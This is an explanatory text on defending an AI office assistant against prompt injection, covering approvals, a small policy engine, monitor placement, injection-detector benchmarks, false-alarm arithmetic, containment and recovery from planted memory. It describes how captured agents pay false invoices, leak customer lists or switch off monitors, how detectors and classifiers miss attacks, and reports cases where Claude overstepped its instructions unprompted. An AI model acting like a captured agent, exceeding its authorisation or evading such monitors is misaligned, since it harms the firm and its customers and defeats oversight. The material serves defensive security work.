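Some actions are hard to undo, such as paying a stranger, deleting records or sending out customer data. For these, the firm can require approval from someone other than the component that proposed the action.

The approval has to cover the exact action that will be carried out. If the manager approves "the stationery invoice" and a captured agent fills in the account number afterwards, her approval gives no protection. In Jing's design, an approval works once and only for the exact bytes that the executor will run, so any later change makes it invalid. The manager should also see the account number from the firm's own record next to the one in the invoice, because a summary written by the captured agent may leave out the difference.

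People get tired of approving actions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded staff may approve unsafe ones. They add that reviewing by voice is much harder than reviewing on a screen, and that even a careful reviewer could miss some attacks, such as data hidden in invisible characters. If checking a payment properly takes two minutes, checking 1,000 payments a month takes 33 hours, and few managers would keep that up. If only 20 of them involve a new account or a large sum, checking just those takes 40 minutes.

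A second model doesn't get tired as a human reviewer does, but the same text may mislead both models. The earlier comparison of diverse checkers suggests that a second model is most useful when it sees only the completed form. For a change of bank details, calling the number already in the supplier's record is better than either check, because the attacker's email cannot alter that number.

### The office assistant rebuilt

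The firm can now rebuild its assistant so that the component that reads mail cannot pay invoices. Payment is a fixed routine, so no model has to plan it.

1. The manager makes a request, and a model matches it to a job on a fixed list, such as "pay the invoices due this week". This model reads no mail.
2. For each email, the software starts a fresh reader model without tools, passwords or memory. The reader fills in a form with the supplier's number, the order number, the invoice number, the amount and the account number.
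3. Ordinary software looks up the supplier and takes the account number from the firm's own record. If the email gives a different one, it holds the invoice.
4. The policy engine, which alone holds the bank authorisation, checks that the invoice matches an open order, that nobody has paid it already and that the amount is within the limit.
5. A change of bank details, or a payment above €5,000, waits for a second employee.

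A separate agent answers questions about customers, reads no mail and can send its answers only to staff. The attacker's original email now fails because the agent that reads it can't change the supplier's record or make a payment, and has no customer list to send.

An attacker can still do several things:

- **Supply false invoice data.** He can bill for goods that never arrived, or inflate a real bill up to the amount of the order. The money goes to the account on record, so this mainly helps a dishonest supplier.
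- **Stay under the limit.** Twenty false invoices for €5,000 each come to €100,000. A daily limit of €10,000 on all payments that go out without a second approval would cap the loss at €10,000 a day until someone notices.
- **Delay genuine payments.** His email can make the reader fill in its form wrongly, and he can send so many requests to change bank details that the staff fall behind or stop checking carefully.
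- **Write to the staff.** If the form has a free-text field, he can use it to tell the manager to confirm the invoice by calling his own number. Fields that accept only digits remove this route.

The new design gives less protection against the dishonest bookkeeper, because the system treats her requests as trusted instructions. The policy engine blocks payments to accounts that are not on record, but she can get around this if she can add a supplier, create an order and approve the payment herself. The firm also has to divide those jobs among its employees.

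### The policy engine as a new single point of failure

Every payment now passes through the policy engine. If the engine breaks down, nobody gets paid, and an attacker who captures it gets the bank authorisation. The firm may seem to have only moved its single point of failure.

The engine is much easier to defend because it can be small, deterministic and open to checking. It compares a few fields and reads no free text, so it cannot follow instructions written in an email. It also gives the same answer whenever the input is the same, so programmers can test a rule once and rely on the result. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why size matters. Ordinary use does not reveal flaws that give unwanted access, so people have to look for them line by line, and they can do that only if the mechanism is small.

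This reply works better for the payment rules than for CaMeL's interpreter, which has to run whole programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some Python features make it hard to prove where information flows, and recommends replacing Python with a language built for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges a known gap in the labels. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the value "no" still depends on the email, but the interpreter may label it trusted.

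Small components also tend to rely on larger ones. OpenSSH's monitor has 900 lines of code, but a total of about 8,400 lines run with privileges, roughly half of them from a cryptography library. The payment engine likewise depends on the supplier records. If an attacker can change a record, the engine will pay the attacker even though it applies its rules correctly.

An attacker could also try to change the rules that limit what an agent may do. Progent prevents an attack from silently loosening these limits. A firm can get the same protection by keeping the rules where no agent can write to them and requiring two people to approve a change.

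A breakdown is less serious than a capture. If the engine blocks all payments when it fails, the firm pays some bills late but loses no money to the attacker. A spare engine would shorten the delay, but the firm would then have to protect a second copy of the bank authorisation.

### Adoption by late 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were recommending that customers divide authority, but their guidance doesn't show how many products did so. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. It advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Meta likewise presents the Rule of Two as a framework for developers, and expects that some popular uses will not fit it, such as agents that work in the background where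 a request for approval would be disruptive.

Some products had parts of this design, such as the ChatGPT restriction that ZombieAgent bypassed. NVIDIA's red team reported in July 2026 that others had little of it. The published results for CaMeL and its successors come from research versions running on test tasks, so they don't show that any widely used assistant works this way.

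## Monitoring an agent and recovering from a compromise

After the firm divides up its office assistant, an attacker can still get false invoices below the approval limit paid. To contain the losses, the firm has to notice the attack and repair what the attacker changed. A monitor is a component that watches an agent and can raise an alarm or block an action. It can also report attacks that the agent resists without telling anyone, as GPT-5.4 often did with the fake login page.

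### Where to put the monitor

| Position | What the monitor sees | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The email, before the agent reads it | Whether the agent will act on it |
| Plans | The steps the agent intends to take, and its reasons | Whether the agent will do what it has written |
| Tool calls | The exact payment, before it goes out | Where the account number came from, unless software has labelled it |
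| Outcomes | Changed records, sent mail and completed payments | Any chance to prevent them |

Monitoring inputs gives the earliest chance to stop an attack, but it may also block a genuine invoice. Monitoring plans shows what the agent intends to do. However, if a fraudulent email has convinced the agent that a supplier changed banks, the plan will include a plausible reason for paying the new account. Checking outcomes, for example by comparing the bank statement with the supplier records every evening, can reveal a theft however the attacker got in, but only after the money has left.

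Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has monitors in two of these positions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if they look like an injection. A classifier then checks the agent's riskier commands before they run, using only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results because they may contain planted instructions, and the agent's own text because its arguments could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

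The classifier loses some information this way. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. But it performed worse in Anthropic's tests when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In the office example, a monitor given the user's messages and the tool calls would receive the manager's request to pay what is due, followed by a change to a supplier's bank details that she never mentioned.

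### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach a protected resource. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set three conditions for one:

- **Always invoked:** no access can go around it.
- **Tamper-proof:** the programs it restricts cannot change it.
- **Small enough to verify:** people can examine all of it and establish that it works.

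If the firm's monitor checks payments but not outgoing mail, an attacker who takes control of the assistant can email out the customer list without the monitor checking it. The attacker can also switch the monitor off if the assistant is able to edit the monitor's settings.

Claude Code's classifier does not meet the first condition. Read-only tools skip it, and so do edits to files inside the user's project, which people can review later through version control. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used maintenance requests of varying specificity and risk. Another model, with some human checking, labelled 142 of the agent's 253 actions as ones the system should have blocked, and 115 of those went ahead. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier and that it wrongly approved the other 64.

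Anthropic guards against tampering. The default rules block the agent from changing its own permissions, and auto mode sets aside any user setting that would let arbitrary programs run unchecked. But no language model meets the third condition, because nobody can establish from its billions of parameters how it will respond to every input. The small policy engine that releases the firm's payments could meet all three. A monitor built on a language model is more useful as an extra check on what the engine's rules can't express.

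### Rules, classifiers and judges

A fixed rule works only if someone can state it exactly. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the permission patterns built into the product. An automated count matched 16.6% of the rules to a pattern, but when people checked a sample, only 35% of the matches were correct, so the true share is lower. A pattern can block a particular file or command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that rule depends on what the file contains.

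A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from examples to score text as harmless or malicious, so it can catch attacks whose wording isn't listed in any rule. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined how well 15 such classifiers work on the text that agents actually read. To produce outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two agent tests, AgentDojo and the customer-service test τ-bench, without any language model. Liu then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. A third test, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

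The table shows six of the detectors and one language model acting as judge. The two false-alarm columns use each detector's normal setting. The detection columns use a setting at which 1% of harmless texts trigger an alarm.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
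| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

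A firm that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. At its normal setting, it gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an attack, and it would have stopped most tasks with no attacker present. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, did best on both agent tests. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the tests, but the search could detect only exact copies.

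Training on similar documents helped detectors more than training on the same attacks. PIGuard had been trained on many of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short, separate prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent test predicted its false-alarm rate on the other fairly well, but the same was not true of detection rates. Liu therefore advises testing detectors on the agent's own tool outputs.

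*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar problem with classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One classifier scored a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time when the test examples came from the same 18 datasets as the training examples. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, so wrong rankings became about 22 times as common. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only ordinary office emails, a classifier can score well by recognising emails.

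A judge is a second language model that answers a question about what the agent reads or does. It can take the user's request into account, which most classifiers can't. In the agent tests, the two judges in Liu's study caught between 54% and 78% of attacks, fewer than the best classifiers did. They checked whether a tool output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, and this question covered some kinds of attack better than others. Both judges were small models, so a stronger one might do better, though it would cost more to run on every action.

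Fomin notes that many published defences have been defeated by attackers who adapted to them. Liu therefore treats detection rates on fixed tests as upper limits on the rates to expect against such attackers.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor detects 90% of malicious actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It produces 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At two minutes per alarm, staff need about 336 hours to check them all.

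An alarm is 90 times as likely on a malicious action as on a harmless one, but there are 9,999 harmless actions for every malicious one, so false alarms outnumber real ones by about 111 to 1. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. This is why *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that a detector with good overall scores can still be unsuitable if it blocks too many legitimate requests.

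Claude Code's classifier uses two stages to reduce false alarms. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. Anthropic reports the following results.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real commands from employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases where Claude exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
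| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For the million actions above, the second stage would cut false alarms from about 85,000 to 4,000, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In these cases the agent also overstepped on its own, with no attacker involved.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had approved. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. This weakness may explain much of the gap between the 17% and 81% miss rates in the test that BestHub summarises, since vague requests leave more room for this error.

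How much a false alarm disrupts a task depends on what the monitor does next. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, 100 harmless actions have a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. If every alarm ended the job, long tasks would often fail. Claude Code instead blocks only that action and tells the agent to look for a safer way. It hands over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

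### Missing the same attacks as the agent

If an attack compromises the agent 10% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of those compromises, 1% of attacks succeed undetected. If text that works on the agent also works on the monitor half the time, 5% of attacks succeed undetected. As with an agent that reviews its own work, the monitor's usefulness depends on how often it misses attacks that have already compromised the agent.

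A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a rough estimate of this rate for a real product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the test ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer. If the reviewer's only effect was to block attacks, it let through about 31% of those that fooled the agent. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

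None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without the extra safeguards, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the monitor. In a separate exercise, the evaluation company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

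Anthropic also compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

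The published counts also show that a second reviewer added little. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, so requiring both to approve would have reduced the misses only to 110. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people who check a few important payments may do much better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes, and Willison points out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands misses 11%.

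Combining automatic detectors also helps only when they miss different attacks. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a combination did much better than the best single detector on one set of malicious emails and messages. On some other attacks it did almost no better, because the detectors caught largely the same ones. The two monitors in Claude Code are more likely to make different errors because the classifier never receives the text that the probe scans. An attacker has to get past the probe, take control of the agent and make it issue a command that fits what the user asked for.

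### Damage before the alarm

The number of harmful actions an attacker can take is at most the agent's action rate multiplied by the delay before someone stops the agent. If the assistant can make 20 payments an hour and the firm takes 15 minutes to detect the attack and stop the assistant, the attacker gets at most 20 × 0.25 = 5 payments. With a limit of €5,000 a payment, the loss is at most €25,000. Halving the rate or the delay halves the maximum loss. Unlike faster detection, a rate limit works even if the monitor never detects the attack.

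Counting actions is less useful against leaks, because one message can contain the whole customer list. The firm can instead limit how many customer records the assistant may open in an hour.

The delay includes the time an alarm waits for someone to read it. A monitor that reacts in a second doesn't help if its one real warning sits unread for days among a hundred false ones. If the assistant runs unchecked for three eight-hour days, it could make 480 payments by the same formula. In an incident that the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reviewed with the affected company, the attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands and took four days to get from its first exploration to a full attack.

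Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance on securing agents that the SANS Institute and the cloud provider AWS published in 2026. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists propose tracking "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. They also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm the problem. A circuit breaker might suspend the firm's assistant if it tries to pay three new accounts in an hour.

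Less obvious thresholds require knowledge of how the agent normally behaves. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. If an attacker captures an agent during that period, the monitor may come to treat the attacker's payments as normal. Fixed limits on amounts and new accounts don't depend on this data, so they can protect the firm from the first day.

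AWS's *Agentic security* recommends tiered responses that contain some behaviour automatically and leave the rest to human judgement. The firm could hold a single payment after one alarm, but stop the whole assistant after an attempt to change the monitor's settings.

### Stopping the attack

A captured agent may not obey an instruction to stop, so software outside the agent has to stop it. Help Net Security lists four layers of containment that Rittenhouse and Johnson want to take effect at the same time:

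- **Credentials:** revoke them and suspend open sessions.
- **Network:** block outgoing traffic.
- **Tools:** disable them and freeze the agent's state.
- **Data:** restrict access and record more of what happens.

The attacker may have copied the bank authorisation or session data to another computer, so the firm has to cancel both as well as switch off the assistant. Blocking outgoing traffic stops copied files from leaving by another route, such as the image address in EchoLeak. Freezing the agent's state instead of deleting it preserves the planted note as evidence of what happened.

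Revoking credentials quickly is easier for firms that replace them regularly. A SANS Institute survey (2026) found that 74% of organisations run agents that need their own credentials, and 92% do not replace those credentials within 90 days. If the firm has never replaced its assistant's bank authorisation, it may discover during an attack that the payroll program uses the same authorisation.

Preparation also saves time. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, reports that the AWS customers who respond fastest to incidents involving AI have prepared by managing accounts that belong to software, collecting activity data, and making decisions about containment. For example, the firm could decide in advance who may cut off access to the bank at night.

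Bills still fall due while the assistant is off. The manager can pay the urgent ones by hand, or a simple program can pay regular bills such as rent to accounts already on record. This fallback needs its own login and a copy of the supplier records that the assistant can't change. Claude Code falls back to manual approval when its classifier keeps blocking actions, and ends the session if nobody is available to approve them. The paid testers' poor results suggest that such a handover works best when the person has only a few decisions to make and knows something is wrong.

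### Restoring a clean copy

Restarting the assistant empties its context window but not its memory, so it loads the attacker's note about the new account and pays that account again. The email may also still be in the mailbox, where it can compromise a clean assistant the next time it reads the mail. The firm has to remove the note, the email, and any changes the compromised assistant made to supplier records.

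The safest way to do this is to restore the memory and records from a copy made before the attack. Suppose the firm makes a copy every midnight, the email arrives on Monday at nine in the morning, and the manager discovers the theft on Thursday. The copies from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday already contain the false account, so the firm has to go back to Monday's. If it keeps copies for only two days, it has no clean one left.

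To choose which backup to restore, the firm has to know when the attack began. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend recording every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct the agent's decisions. They also recommend keeping unalterable backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them. Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent could delete the logs or corrupt every backup.

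Restoring Monday's records also erases the record of genuine work done since then. If the assistant paid 30 real invoices between Monday and Thursday, the restored records show them as unpaid, and the assistant may pay them again. The firm should compare the records with the bank's statement before it allows new payments. Restoring the records doesn't recover stolen money, and the attacker still has the customer list.

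### Recovery on a schedule

A captured agent can behave normally for weeks, so a firm that restores its agents only after an alarm may act too late. In 2002 Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, described a system that refreshes each of its replicas regularly, even when nobody suspects a fault. A refresh works as follows:

1. A timer that the attacker can't alter without physical access interrupts the replica and starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory.
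2. The program saves the replica's data and restarts it with code that matches a stored digital fingerprint.
3. The replica discards its old keys and sets up new ones, so that an attacker who copied the old keys can't impersonate it.
4. The replica compares its saved data with the other replicas' data and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

The replica keeps its data during the restart because it may be healthy. If the program erased healthy data, the refresh itself could bring the system down.

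Without scheduled recovery, the system is safe only if fewer than a third of its replicas fail during its whole lifetime. With it, the system can survive any number of failures, as long as fewer than a third occur within a limited period called the window of vulnerability. Its length is

T = 2Tₖ + Tᵣ,

where Tₖ is the longest time between key changes and Tᵣ is the longest time from a replica's failure to its recovery. If the replicas change keys every minute and recover within ten minutes of failing, the window is 12 minutes. An attacker who needs two of four replicas then has to capture both within those 12 minutes instead of over several years.

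The same idea helps the firm's voting group when captures persist. The table uses the earlier example of three agents, each captured with probability 0.1 per attempt, and an attacker who makes ten attempts to control two of them.

| When the firm refreshes all three agents | Chance that the attacker gets a majority |
|---|---|
| After every attempt | 25% |
| After every two attempts | 39% |
| After every five attempts | 60% |
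| Never | 72% |

With a refresh after every five attempts, the group is barely safer than a single agent, for which the figure was 65%.

Refreshing the agents does not fix a weakness they share, so an email that can compromise all three payment agents can do so again after each refresh until the firm removes the email or fixes the weakness. Corrupt data is also harder to recognise than in Castro and Liskov's system. Two uncompromised language-model agents may write different notes about the same invoice, so a difference between their memories does not show that one has been corrupted.

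The firm has no replicas to compare a single agent with, but it can start every job with an empty context window, the original instructions and only the memory entries that match an approved record. In the rebuilt office assistant, the model that reads the mail already starts afresh for every email and has no memory, so an attacker who captures it loses control once it finishes the current email.
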